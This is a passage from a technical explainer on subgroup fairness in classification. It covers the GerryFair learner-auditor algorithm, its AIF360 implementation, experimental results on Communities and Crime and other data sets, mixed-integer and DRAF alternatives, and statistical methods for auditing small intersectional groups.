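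If the auditor names one group per round, the algorithm doesn't have to store a multiplier for every group. After 1,000 rounds, at most 1,000 groups have ever had a nonzero multiplier, and it stores only those. The auditor still has to find the worst group in each round, and probably no efficient algorithm can always solve this auditing problem. The theory therefore assumes two oracles, one that solves cost-sensitive classification over the classifiers in H and another that solves it over the groups in G.

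### The payoff and the cap C

The learner picks a randomized classifier Q. Let FP(Q) be its overall false positive rate and FP(Q, g) its rate within group g, whose share α counts only members with label 0. Each group has two constraints, which hold when these quantities are at most zero:

Φ⁺(Q, g) = α·[FP(Q) − FP(Q, g)] − γ (the group's rate is too low),
Φ⁻(Q, g) = α·[FP(Q, g) − FP(Q)] − γ (the group's rate is too high).

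The learner tries to minimize, and the auditor to maximize,

err(Q) + Σ_g [λ_g⁺·Φ⁺(Q, g) + λ_g⁻·Φ⁻(Q, g)],

where the multipliers λ are nonnegative and add up to at most C. This cap does the same job as B in exponentiated gradient. As in that game, the best response is to put the whole cap on the most violated constraint, or to set every multiplier to zero if Q violates none. A move by the auditor is therefore just a group and a sign, or nothing.

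There are infinitely many linear threshold rules, but rules that select the same people impose the same constraint. With 18 numerical attributes, threshold rules can select at most about 10^44 different groups from 2,000 records, so the game is finite and has an equilibrium. A fair classifier exists if H contains the classifier that refuses everyone, since its false positive rate is zero in every group.

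*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* proves the same guarantee for an approximate equilibrium as Agarwal and colleagues did, with C in place of B. If neither player can gain more than ν by switching, the excess error is again at most 2ν, and every group satisfies

α·β ≤ γ + (1 + 2ν)/C.

### The learner's best response

Given the multipliers, the learner has to turn the penalties into a cost for each person. Let q_g be the share of the people with label 0 who belong to group g. With n records, the two terms in the constraints are

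α·FP(h) = (1/n) Σ h(Xᵢ)·q_g and α·FP(h, g) = (1/n) Σ h(Xᵢ)·g(xᵢ),

where both sums run over the people with label 0. The first equation holds because FP(h) divides the number of false positives by the number of people with label 0, and α is q_g times that number, divided by n. Subtracting the second term from the first gives

Φ⁺(h, g) + γ = (1/n) Σ h(Xᵢ)·[q_g − g(xᵢ)],

and Φ⁻(h, g) + γ is the same sum with the opposite sign. The γ terms do not depend on h, so the learner can drop them. After multiplying everything by n, the costs for a person with label 0 are

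C0ᵢ = 0,
C1ᵢ = 1 + Σ_g (λ_g⁺ − λ_g⁻)·[q_g − g(xᵢ)].

For a person with label 1, C0 is 0 and C1 is −1, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for predicting 0. For demographic parity, the fairness term applies to everyone, and q_g becomes the group's share of the whole population.

Suppose a group has 40% of the defaulters and its false positive rate is too low. With a multiplier of 1 on that constraint, the cost of approving a defaulter falls by 0.6 inside the group and rises by 0.4 outside it. As with the earlier costs, these changes sum to zero over all defaulters, so they don't affect the total cost of approving everyone.

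One version of *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* prints the bracket as (q_g − 1)·g(xᵢ), which gives the right change for members but none for non-members. With that formula, approving everyone would be rewarded for reducing a disparity, even though every group would have the same rate. The correct bracket appears in the appendix of a follow-up paper by Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*.

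### The auditor's best response

The auditor's problem has the same form, but now Q is fixed and the group is the unknown. Write Q(Xᵢ) for the probability that Q approves person i. Then

Φ⁺(Q, g) + γ = (1/n) Σ g(xᵢ)·[FP(Q) − Q(Xᵢ)],

again summing over the people with label 0. To find the group whose false positive rate is too low by the most, the auditor gives each of these people a cost of Q(Xᵢ) − FP(Q) for being in the group and 0 for being left out. People with label 1 cost nothing either way. A second search with the signs reversed looks for a rate that is too high. The auditor keeps the group with the larger result and compares it with γ.

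The first bank's rule had an overall false positive rate of 0.32, so each refused defaulter adds 0.32 to the sum and each approved one subtracts 0.68. Group b had 16 refused and 4 approved defaulters, so its total is 16 × 0.32 − 4 × 0.68 = 2.4. Dividing by the 200 borrowers gives 0.012, the same α·β as before.

### Follow the Perturbed Leader

In exponentiated gradient, the multiplier player adjusts gradually and the classifier player gives a best response in every round. GerryFair's auditor can jump from one group to a completely different one, so in the theory the auditor gives the best responses and the learner uses a low-regret method.

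The learner uses Follow the Perturbed Leader, which adds random noise to the costs before picking the best classifier against the auditor's past choices. Without the noise, the learner would be predictable and could keep swinging from one extreme classifier to another. The noise makes its choices change more smoothly. Because a classifier's total cost is a sum over n records, the learner needs only n random numbers per call, however many classifiers H contains.

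The algorithm works as follows:

1. The learner adds up the costs from all the auditor's past choices, adds a random amount to each person's cost of approval, and calls the oracle. It repeats this m times with fresh noise, which produces a sample of m classifiers.
2. The auditor finds the worst-treated group for an equal mixture of those m classifiers and puts C on it, or sets every multiplier to zero if no group exceeds γ.
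3. After T rounds, the algorithm draws past rounds at random, repeats the noisy oracle call for each one, and returns an equal mixture of the resulting classifiers.

The sampling is necessary because the noise defines a distribution over far too many classifiers to write down.

Theorem 4.2 states that this procedure takes polynomial time, apart from the oracle calls. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error exceeds that of the best fair randomized classifier by at most about ν, and α·β exceeds γ by at most a constant times ν. The proof sets C = 1/ν and

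T = 4√n·ln(2/δ)/ν⁴.

For n = 2,000 and ν = 0.1, this is about 1.79 million times ln(2/δ), or 6.6 million rounds for δ = 0.05. The noise added to a person's cost can then be as large as the total from 17,000 rounds at the highest possible cost. The noise outweighs the real costs early on and matters less as they accumulate.

Each round also needs many oracle calls. For linear threshold groups on 18 attributes, the paper's formula for m gives about 93 million times a constant that the proof doesn't specify. The total is over 600 trillion calls times the same constant.

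Even then, the guarantee is weak. With ν = 0.1, the bound for approximate equilibria allows an excess error of 0.2 and an excess α·β of 0.12. In the first bank's data, where a quarter of the borrowers defaulted, α·β for false positives cannot exceed 0.0625, so any classifier would satisfy the fairness guarantee. Setting ν to 0.01 lowers the possible excess to about 0.01 but raises the number of rounds to 66 billion. Theorem 4.2 is best read as a proof that a huge number of groups doesn't by itself make fair learning intractable, as long as the two oracles exist.

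### Fictitious play

The algorithm that people run is simpler. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949, each player treats the opponent's past moves as a mixture and gives a best response to it. GerryFair starts with some classifier h₀ and with all multipliers at zero. In each round:

1. The learner averages all the past multipliers, computes the costs for that average and calls its oracle once to get a new classifier.
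2. The auditor forms an equal mixture of all the past classifiers, finds the worst-treated group and puts C on it, or sets the multipliers to zero if no group exceeds γ.

The output is an equal mixture of all the classifiers. Training is deterministic, so two runs with the same data and settings give the same result. Each round needs only one call to the learner's oracle and two to the auditor's.

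The disadvantage is a much weaker convergence guarantee. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games, but only in the limit. Kearns and colleagues say the guarantee holds after an exponential number of steps. Game theorists had conjectured that convergence is generally fast, but in 2014 Daskalakis and Pan published a counterexample to a strong form of that conjecture.

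### Two rounds on the gerrymandering population

The four-group population from the gerrymandering example shows how the learner and the auditor interact. If repayment were a coin toss, every rule based on race and sex would have an error of 50%, and the learner would have nothing to trade off. Suppose instead, as in the multicalibration example, that black men and white women repay 80% of the time, and black women and white men 20% of the time. Each group makes up a quarter of the applicants. Black men who default are then 5% of all applicants, as are white women who default, while black women and white men who default are 20% each.

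The most accurate rule approves black men and white women and refuses everyone else, with an error of 20%. Its false positive rate is 20% overall, for each race and for each sex, but 100% for black men and for white women and zero for the other two groups. Each of these four groups has an α·β of 0.04. Let h₀ be this rule, let G contain all linear threshold groups, and set γ = 0.01 and C = 10.

**Round 1.** All multipliers are zero, so the learner minimizes the error and returns the same rule as before. The auditor finds four intersections and their complements tied at 0.04. Suppose its oracle returns black women, whose false positive rate is too low. The auditor then puts a multiplier of 10 on the corresponding constraint.

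**Round 2.** The learner averages this with the initial zero and gets a multiplier of 5. Black women have 40% of the defaulters, so approving one of their defaulters now costs 1 + 5 × (0.4 − 1) = −2, while approving any other defaulter costs 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3. Approving a repayer still costs −1. The average cost of approval is therefore:

| Group | Defaulters | Repayers | Average cost of approval | Decision |
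|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 80% at −2 | 20% at −1 | −1.8 | Approve |
| Black men | 20% at 3 | 80% at −1 | −0.2 | Approve |
| White women | 20% at 3 | 80% at −1 | −0.2 | Approve |
| White men | 80% at 3 | 20% at −1 | 2.2 | Refuse |

The new rule refuses only white men, and its error is 35%. The auditor selects black women again because the mixture it audits does not yet include the new rule, only the two earlier copies of the original.

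In the third round, the auditor's mixture includes the new rule, so it approves black women a third of the time. Their false positive rate now equals the overall rate of a third. But the mixture never approves white men, whose α·β has risen to 0.067, so the auditor switches to them. The worst violation is now larger than at the start, so a user who stops this early can end up with a less fair classifier than the one trained without regard to fairness.

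At equilibrium for this population, one optimal mixture uses the original rule a quarter of the time and otherwise gives everyone the same answer, either approval or refusal. Its largest α·β is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, which equals γ, and its error is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 42.5%.

This example also shows why the cap C must be large enough. Reducing α·β from 0.04 to 0.01 raises the error by 0.225, or 7.5 for each unit of α·β. If C were 5, the penalty for violating the limit would be smaller than the increase in error from obeying it, and the learner's best choice would be the original gerrymandered rule. The right value depends on the data, and *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* gives no formula for it. Kearns and colleagues use C = 10 in their experiments and report that larger values made no qualitative difference on their data sets.

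### Linear regression in place of the oracles

Neither player has an exact oracle, so the code uses the same heuristic for both. It fits one linear regression to the costs of labelling people 0 and another to the costs of labelling them 1, then gives each person the label with the lower predicted cost. C0, the cost of label 0, is always zero here, so the first regression predicts zero for everyone. The heuristic therefore produces a linear threshold rule, which assigns label 1 wherever the second regression predicts a negative cost. The learner's regressions use all the features, while the auditor's use only the protected attributes.

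Least squares is fast, but it minimizes the squared error of the predicted costs rather than the total cost of the decisions. Suppose three income bands have equal numbers of people, and approval costs −1 in the lowest band, −1 in the middle band and +10 in the highest. The best threshold rule approves the lower two. The regression line predicts costs of about −2.8, 2.7 and 8.2, so the heuristic refuses the middle band.

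With this replacement, neither Theorem 4.2 nor the convergence proof for fictitious play applies. If the learner's regression misses the best classifier, the result may be less accurate than it could be, but the user can still measure its error. But if the auditor's regression misses the worst group, the classifier looks fairer than it is. Agarwal and colleagues' reduction can't miss the worst group on the training records, because the software can compute the disparity of every listed group directly.

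This happens in the traced population, where linear regression cannot detect the original rule, just as it could not in the first gerrymandering example. The auditor therefore finds no violation, while an exact oracle finds a violation of 0.04.

Any violation the heuristic finds is real, so Kearns and colleagues treat the auditor's result as a lower bound on the true unfairness. With only two protected attributes, a user can also check a fine grid of threshold groups by brute force, without a regression.

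### The GerryFair code and AIF360's version

The authors' own code, *GerryFair*, is on GitHub under the Algowatch Project. It trains classifiers, audits the predictions of other models, plots the trade-off between error and unfairness, and includes data sets for experiments. Users clone the repository and run their scripts from its parent folder. The learner can be any scikit-learn-style binary classifier, with linear regression as the default, but the groups are always defined by linear threshold rules over the protected attributes. The code supports equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

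AIF360 includes the method as GerryFairClassifier, which runs fictitious play. Its defaults are far from the settings in AIF360's *demo gerryfair.ipynb*, a notebook that demonstrates the class on the Adult data:

| Setting | Meaning | Default | Notebook's first example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Cap on the multipliers | 10 | 100 |
| gamma | Allowed α·β | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| max_iters | Maximum number of rounds | 10 | 500 |
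| fairness_def | Rate to equalize | False positive | False positive |
| predictor | Learner's regression | Linear | Linear |

Ten rounds are enough to test that the code runs, but not to train a classifier for use. According to the notebook, 500 rounds is about a tenth of what earlier experiments needed to converge, and a comment in its code recommends at least 1,000 for real experiments. Training also stops early by default once the auditor finds no violation above gamma. Because the auditor is a heuristic, training can stop while a large violation remains, and in the traced population this could happen in the first round.

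Users can replace the learner's linear regression with a regression tree, kernel ridge regression or support vector regression. This makes H richer but doesn't improve the audit, which still covers only linear groups. The function rich_subgroup audits any set of predictions, including probabilities from a model that the user can't inspect. The function generate_heatmap does the brute-force check for two protected attributes and plots the unfairness of each group.

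The pareto method trains one model for each value of gamma in a list and reports its error and its violations for both false positives and false negatives. Reporting both is useful because training limits only one of the two rates. According to the notebook, a strict limit on false positive violations may push the learner toward giving everyone the same prediction, which also equalizes false negative rates. But if H is rich enough, the learner may reduce its error by letting false negative rates differ more across groups.

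The documentation is inconsistent about demographic parity. AIF360's page lists it as a third option for fairness_def, but the original GerryFair code accepts only the two error rates. So does Lale, a Python library that wraps AIF360's class. The theory covers demographic parity, so this is a limit of the software. Anyone who needs demographic parity should first check that the option works.

Fictitious play produces a randomized classifier, but by default the predict method turns it into a fixed rule that approves everyone whose probability of approval is above 0.5. The fairness limit applied to the randomized classifier, and the fixed rule may violate it. In the traced population, one optimal randomized classifier uses the original rule with probability 1/4, approves everyone with probability 3/8 and refuses everyone with probability 3/8. It approves black men and white women 62.5% of the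 time and the other two groups 37.5% of the time, which just meets the limit of 0.01. Cutting those probabilities off at 0.5 brings back the original gerrymandered rule, with an α·β of 0.04. Setting threshold to False makes predict return the probabilities, and the user can then draw each decision at random.

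## What experiments show about subgroup-fair learning

Because GerryFair's code replaces the oracles with linear regression, only experiments can show how well it works. In its creators' tests, it often made classifiers much fairer to subgroups with a modest loss of accuracy. Constraining only marginal groups usually left more unfairness. But these tests measured unfairness on the training data, mostly with the same heuristic auditor that GerryFair uses in training. A 2026 study found that this auditor misses worse-treated groups.

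### Communities and Crime

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* tested the fictitious-play version of GerryFair on Communities and Crime, a data set of 1,994 US communities. The data come from the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of law enforcement and the FBI's 1995 crime figures. The task is to predict whether a community is among the 30% with the most violent crime, so a false positive is a community wrongly labelled as high-crime.

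The classifiers were linear threshold rules over all 122 features. The protected groups were all those that a linear threshold rule could define over 18 of those features, including the racial makeup of the residents and of the police force, and the average incomes of different racial groups. The data set suits a first test because its many numerical protected attributes produce a huge number of possible groups. Each record is a community, so the constraint protects groups of communities rather than groups of people. The cap C on the multipliers was 10.

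Predicting low crime everywhere has an error of 0.30. GerryFair produced classifiers with lower error, ranging from 0.21 with no measured unfairness to 0.12 with an unfairness (α·β) of 0.025. At 0.025, the worst-treated group has about 50 more or fewer false positives than it would at the overall rate.

In the paper's latest version (December 2018), most runs had levelled off by 6,000 rounds and nearly settled by 8,000. An earlier version gives these figures as 50,000 and 100,000 but reports the same range of trade-offs.

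These trade-offs are the best from all rounds of every run, not just from the final classifiers. They probably look somewhat too good, because a round is more likely to count among the best if the auditor missed the worst-treated group.

### Four data sets

Kearns and colleagues then ran the same algorithm on four data sets, again with linear classifiers, linear threshold groups and C = 10:

| Data set | Records | Prediction | Features | Protected attributes | Error of the majority guess |
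|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime | 128 | 18 | 0.30 |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 10 | 4 | 0.49 |
| Student | 396 | Course performance | 30 | 5 | 0.47 |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of $50,000 or more | 14 | 3 | 0.50 |

Kearns and colleagues randomly sampled about 2,000 records from each of the much larger Adult and Law School datasets so that the two labels were about equally common. In the full datasets, one label was so much more common than the other that errors were hard to compare. The errors measured on the samples therefore don't apply to the original populations. The values of α·β don't apply either, because α counts only people with label 0, and balancing the labels changed their share of the data.

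GerryFair converged within thousands of rounds on Law School and behaved similarly on Communities and Crime. On Adult, it had not converged after about 180,000 rounds. The error was still oscillating, the measured unfairness was very noisy, and loosening the limit γ did not reliably lower the error. The algorithm also converged less well on Student. Kearns and colleagues suggest that the imperfect learner and auditor caused these problems. They still consider the algorithm useful in such cases for searching for classifiers with different trade-offs.

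GerryFair's early rounds can be misleading even when it converges. On Communities and Crime, error and unfairness sometimes rose together at first, as in the small example earlier. With a strict limit, unfairness then hovered around γ for a long time as the learner reduced its error and the auditor penalized each new violation.

Making the classifiers fairer reduced accuracy by different amounts on different data sets. On Communities and Crime, reducing α·β from 0.026 to below 0.005 raised the error from 0.12 to 0.16. The worst-treated group's excess or shortfall of false positives fell from about 52 communities to fewer than 10, while total mistakes rose by about 80. Further reductions raised the error more steeply, and the error varied by almost 10 percentage points across the whole range of trade-offs. On Law School, accuracy fell at a roughly constant rate as unfairness decreased. On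 Adult, some reductions in unfairness raised the error only a little, while others raised it much more. On Student, removing all the unfairness that the auditor could find raised the error by about 2 percentage points, or eight more misclassified students.

### Are marginal constraints enough?

An earlier version of *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* tested on Communities and Crime whether fairness to marginal groups usually brings fairness to their intersections. If it did, Agarwal and colleagues' simpler reduction would be enough. The experiment split each of the 18 protected attributes at its mean, giving 36 marginal groups, and applied that reduction to them. After 13 rounds, every marginal group's false positive rate was within 0.03 of the overall rate.

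An audit of the linear threshold groups then found one with a weight of 0.674 and a false positive rate 0.26 above the overall rate. It consisted roughly of communities whose police forces had relatively many Black or Hispanic officers, or relatively few Asian officers.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the experiment. The paper calls the gap of 0.26 a 61% increase, which implies an overall false positive rate of about 0.43. Since 70% of the communities are not high-crime, false positives alone would make the error about 0.30, no better than predicting low crime everywhere. Yet the paper describes the error as not far above that of an unconstrained classifier. The latest version omits this test and refers readers to the four-data-set study, which is better evidence.

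In that study, Kearns and colleagues again split numerical attributes at their means and used their own implementation of the reduction. The reduction made the classifiers fair to marginal groups, but on three of the four data sets they were much less fair to subgroups than GerryFair's. On the fourth, Law School, the marginal constraints did almost as well as GerryFair. Law School has only four protected attributes, but that alone doesn't explain the result, since Adult has three and showed a large gap.

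Except on Student, tightening the marginal constraints also reduced subgroup unfairness, though less than GerryFair did. The study shows most of these differences only in plots, but it gives numbers for Student. There, the marginal constraints never brought α·β below 0.002 and raised the error by more than 3 points, while GerryFair brought α·β to zero and raised the error by about 2 points. However, with 396 students, an α·β of 0.002 amounts to less than one false positive, so the difference in fairness hardly matters.

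The comparison also mixes the effect of ignoring intersections with the effect of using coarse cutoffs. A linear threshold group can be an intersection, but it can also be a marginal group with a different cutoff, such as the tenth of communities with the most Black residents. A constraint that splits communities only at the mean does not protect that group. Part of the remaining unfairness may therefore come from the cutoffs, and a fairer test would have given the reduction several bands for each attribute.

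A few classifiers trained with marginal constraints were slightly better than GerryFair's on both error and subgroup fairness. This could not happen with perfect oracles, because GerryFair would then find the best trade-offs.

### Results on the training data

Kearns and colleagues trained and evaluated on the same records because they wanted to study the algorithm's behavior. They left tests of how well its results generalize to new data for later work.

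The theory gives little reassurance for data sets this small. For 122 features and 18 protected attributes, the VC dimensions are 123 and 19. With 1,994 records, and ignoring constants, the bound on the difference between α·β in the sample and in the population is

√(142 · ln(1,994) / 1,994) ≈ 0.74.

On Communities and Crime, α·β for false positives can't exceed 0.175, so this bound is uninformative. Such bounds are usually very pessimistic. Kearns and colleagues expected real results to be much better, but their experiments don't test whether they are.

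### How much the auditor misses

To check the auditor, Kearns and colleagues ran GerryFair on Communities and Crime with the limit γ set to zero and only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents. In each round, they also computed α·β directly for 400 combinations of weights on those attributes.

In the first round, the largest α·β was 0.028, and 61% of the combinations had a value above 0.02. The direction of the unfairness had reversed by round 7 and again by round 13. The swings shrank, and by round 1,301 no combination had an α·β above 0.0028. So in this case the regression-based auditor did lead the learner to a classifier that was much fairer to all the groups in the grid.

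The test was easy, though, because two attributes leave few ways for unfairness to go undetected, and the grid covered only rules with a cutoff of zero. Doubling both weights in such a rule gives the same group, so many of the 400 combinations were duplicates.

Němeček and colleagues compared GerryFair's auditor with a mixed-integer program on data with up to 12 protected attributes. They used 2018 census survey data for California to build five prediction tasks: income, public health insurance, moving house, employment and commuting time. For each task, they used the true labels in place of a classifier's decisions and searched samples of 50,000 people for the group with the largest α·β under demographic parity. A commercial solver had up to 10,000 seconds to solve the mixed-integer program.

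Among linear threshold groups, the solver consistently found groups that were treated notably worse than those GerryFair found. The solver often started its search from GerryFair's answer, which gave it an advantage, but any worse-treated group it found is still one that GerryFair's auditor missed.

The solver did not prove that the linear groups it found were the worst. It did prove this for conjunctions, and ten minutes were enough to get the same results. In another test on the full data sets (up to 378,817 records), the solver also usually beat GerryFair. In a typical run it came within 2% of its final result after a few minutes, although it took about 1.3 hours to overtake GerryFair on the employment task.

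The commuting task illustrates why Němeček and colleagues prefer conjunctions. The conjunction with the largest α·β was white women, while the linear group the solver found was a weighted sum of 18 terms.

### Training with mixed-integer optimization

Němeček and colleagues also built this search into training. Their program looks for an unfairly treated conjunction using a 0-or-1 variable for each attribute value, such as "female". The variable is 1 if the group requires that value, and a person belongs to the group if they have every required value. The solver sets the variables to find a group whose α·β exceeds γ.

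A second program looks for the linear classifier with the lowest error, counting both labels equally. The first program then searches for a group that this classifier treats unfairly. If it finds one, the method adds a constraint for that group and continues. Like GerryFair, the method handles only groups that it has found to be treated unfairly. But it forbids each violation instead of penalizing it, so it needs no cap C. It also returns one fixed rule instead of a mixture.

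The method needed very few constraints:

| Task | Protected attributes | Possible conjunctions | Average number constrained | Average for linear groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 1,229 | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Public health insurance | 12 | 56,008,799 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| Moving house | 11 | 11,567,699 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Employment | 11 | 18,381,599 | 22.5 | 15.9 |
| Commuting time | 6 | 47,339 | 5.0 | 10.7 |

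No run constrained more than 47 groups. A few groups can be enough because a classifier that treats them fairly often treats similar groups fairly too.

The test used during training limited α·β for false positives to 0.01. The limit was 0.005 for the moving-house task, where an unconstrained classifier already met 0.01. Each run used 10,000 people for training and another 10,000 for testing, with a time limit of four hours. The baselines were a classifier without fairness constraints and GerryFair. Němeček and colleagues evaluated all the methods on conjunctions.

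The new method lost a modest amount of accuracy compared with the unconstrained classifier, and on some tasks almost none. It met the limit almost exactly on the training data. On the test data, training with conjunctions gave violations slightly above the limit, mostly less than 1.5 times the limit. Training with linear groups usually kept α·β within the limit there too, often with accuracy as good as GerryFair's or better.

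GerryFair was less reliable. On the health insurance task, it had lower accuracy and exceeded the limit even on the training data, although conjunctions are a narrower class than the linear groups it is designed to protect.

This is the most direct independent evidence against GerryFair here, but the test may understate how well GerryFair can perform. Němeček and colleagues stopped it after at most 2,880 rounds to match the four-hour limit, while its creators needed far more rounds on Communities and Crime and on Adult. GerryFair often took almost twice the four hours anyway, so a user with limited time would still have done better with the solver. If the test used GerryFair's default setting, which turns the mixture into a fixed rule, that conversion could also have caused some of the violations.

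Mixed-integer optimization is limited by the complexity of the classifier. It worked well for linear rules, and a penalty on the number of features removed more than half of the coefficients, mostly with little effect on accuracy. But in a preliminary test with sets of three "and" rules, the solver sometimes struggled to find an accurate classifier. Since searching for groups scales better than training, Němeček and colleagues suggest combining their group search with other training methods, such as those for neural networks.

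### Protecting only groups with enough data

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* introduces DRAF, a training method that protects every marginal group, every combination of two attributes, and only those full intersections above a minimum share of the data. In the Communities and Crime dataset, 18 yes-or-no attributes allow 262,144 full intersections, but only 1,180 contain any communities, and only five contain more than 1% of the data. With a minimum share of 1%, DRAF therefore protects at most 36 marginal groups, 612 two-attribute combinations and five full intersections.

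DRAF trains a classifier against an adversary to give all these groups the same distribution of scores, which is stricter than requiring equal approval rates. Each person has a list with +1 for every protected group they belong to and −1 for every other group. The adversary fits a weight for each group and a function of the classifier's score, so that the function predicts the weighted sum of the list as closely as possible. The method is called "doubly regressing" because the adversary adjusts both sides of this regression.

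If every group has the same distribution of scores, the scores contain no information about membership, and the adversary can't use them to predict its weighted total of group memberships. The classifier therefore minimizes its ordinary loss plus a multiple of the adversary's success. If the adversary puts all its weight on one group, its success measures how much that group's scores differ from everyone else's. The adversary's best result is at least as large as the worst group's gap, so reducing it limits the gap for every protected group.

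One adversary is enough for any number of groups. In a timing test on 65,536 artificial records, increasing the number of intersections from 16 to 16,384 raised the running time by only 27%. Unlike α·β, the gap is not weighted by group size, so an intersection just above the minimum share counts as much as a large group. An intersection just below the minimum is protected only through the larger groups that contain it.

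The main experiments used small neural networks and measured demographic parity on test data, averaged over five random splits:

| Data set | Records | Protected attributes | Full intersections present | With at most 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 3,365 | 3 | 24 | 3 |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | 1,180 | 1,175 |

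The baselines were a penalty on marginal disparities, a method labelled GerryFair, and a post-processing method that adjusts the scores for one protected attribute after another. On Adult and the Dutch census, DRAF, the marginal penalty, and GerryFair did about equally well. On CivilComments, the marginal penalty was worse for subgroups. On Communities and Crime, DRAF had better trade-offs than the marginal penalty for marginal groups and subgroups, and better trade-offs than GerryFair for marginal groups.

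That last result is weak evidence about the original GerryFair. The released code doesn't support demographic parity, so the researchers wrote their own version, which adds a penalty for the worst full intersection and trains by gradient descent. Their version has no game between a learner and an auditor. It also ignores the marginal groups, which the original's constraint covers, and it did worse than DRAF on those groups. The 18 protected attributes also differed from those in the 2018 experiment. They included immigration and language but not the makeup of the police force.

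In a separate test on Adult, a version of DRAF for equalized odds had smaller fairness gaps than FairICP, another adversarial method, at the same accuracy of 80.4%. Accuracy without a fairness constraint was 85.5%. The largest size-weighted gaps for full intersections, averaged over true and false positive rates, were 0.003 for DRAF, 0.009 for FairICP and 0.042 for the unconstrained classifier.

DRAF's benefits depended on group size. On test data, it consistently treated large intersections more fairly than an unconstrained classifier did, whatever the minimum share. Medium-sized intersections benefited only if the minimum share was low enough. For the smallest, the change in disparity varied widely, and disparity often stayed the same or increased, even when a lower minimum share included more of them in training.

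## Auditing small intersecting groups with limited data and access

DRAF's results for the smallest intersections were erratic partly because a test set contains too few of their members to measure how a classifier treats them. Even an auditor with enough computing power to check every group instantly would still know little about the approval rate of a group with 20 members in the records.

### How many members an audit needs

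Suppose the auditor has a random sample of n members of one group. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the group's approval rate in the sample is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²),

which is 738 members for an error of 5 percentage points. To get the same precision for all 59,049 conjunctions of ten yes-or-no attributes at once, the auditor splits the 5% chance of failure among them. The formula becomes ln(2 × 59,049/0.05)/(2ε²), or 2,935 members in each group. The size of the full sample then depends on how rare the group is:

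| | Members needed | Records if the group is 10% of people | If it is 1% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 738 | 7,400 | 74,000 | 740,000 |
| All 59,049 groups | 2,935 | 29,000 | 290,000 | 2.9 million |

Checking 59,049 groups instead of one takes four times as many records, while checking a group one hundredth the size takes a hundred times as many. Groups with 0.1% of the population are also common, since every group defined by all ten attributes is about that size if the attributes are independent and evenly split.

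Hoeffding's inequality somewhat overstates the sample needed. The normal approximation gives about 380 members to audit one group and 2,400 per group to audit all of them at once. But an audit of false positive rates needs more records, because it uses only people with label 0, here those who default. If a quarter of a group defaults, the requirement rises from 2.9 million records to 11.7 million.

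The size-weighted audit described earlier needs far fewer records, but its margin of error is one percentage point of the population, which is ten times the size of a group that makes up 0.1% of the population.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* proves a bound for DRAF's own measure that shows the same pattern. One term in the bound is proportional to √(ln(2nM)/m), where n is the number of records, M is the number of protected groups and m is the size of the smallest group. On Communities and Crime, going from the 36 marginal groups to all 653 groups that DRAF might protect raises this term by 12%, while reducing the smallest group from 10% to 1% of the data more than triples it. At 1%, or 20 communities, the term exceeds the largest possible gap between groups, so the bound is useless.

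### Searching many groups without false alarms

Suppose a classifier approves people at random, and the auditor tests each of the 59,049 conjunctions at the usual 5% significance level. Even if every group is large enough for the test to work, about 2,950 will look unfairly treated by chance.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, as in the calculation above. A gap then has to be about 4.9 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 2. For a group of 100 people with an approval rate near 50%, that means a gap of about 25 percentage points instead of 10.

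Bonferroni's correction ignores the overlap between groups. Black women over 40 are also Black women, so if the sample happens to overstate one group's approval rate, it probably overstates the other's too. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, take account of this with the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data. Their method needs only the model's decisions on records held out from training, along with true labels if the fairness measure uses them:

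1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit records, with replacement.
2. For each group, calculate how far its disparity in the new sample is from its disparity in the original records, and scale the difference according to the group's size.
3. Record the largest scaled difference across all groups.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

This percentile gives a margin of error for every group. In large samples, all the resulting bounds hold at once with 95% probability. The number of groups can be infinite, as long as their VC dimension is finite.

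Rare groups remain hard to measure with this method. The auditor picks a minimum share of the data, such as 1%. For groups above that share, the margin shrinks with the square root of the group's size, as in an ordinary confidence interval. For groups below it, the margin widens much faster as the group gets smaller. A group with 0.1% of the data gets a margin 100 times as wide as a group with 1%, whereas an ordinary confidence interval would be about three times as wide. In simulations with 100 to 1,600 records, 90% bounds of this kind all held at once in 81% to 91% of trials, so they can be too narrow when data are scarce.

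Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for flagging a group as unfairly treated than for certifying that the classifier treats it acceptably, because a false certificate may end the inquiry, whereas someone can still investigate a false flag. For flags, they limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The auditor sorts the groups from the smallest p-value, which is the strongest evidence of unfairness, to the largest. With 50 groups and a 10% limit, the auditor finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.1 × k/50, and flags the first k groups. Bonferroni's correction at the same level would compare every p-value with 0.1/50.

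They applied this to COMPAS data on 6,781 defendants and flagged intersections of race, sex and age whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. The flagged groups included nearly every group of people under 25. Among Black defendants, the flagged groups were the younger ones, which an audit by race alone would not have revealed.

An auditor can also search for the worst-treated group and then test it on different records, because the group that looks worst is likely to be one whose disparity the sample exaggerates. For infinite collections of groups, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the records, using one part to find a short list of groups and the other to test them. If the search produces a single group, 738 new members are enough to measure its approval rate to within 5 percentage points.

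### Borrowing information from related groups

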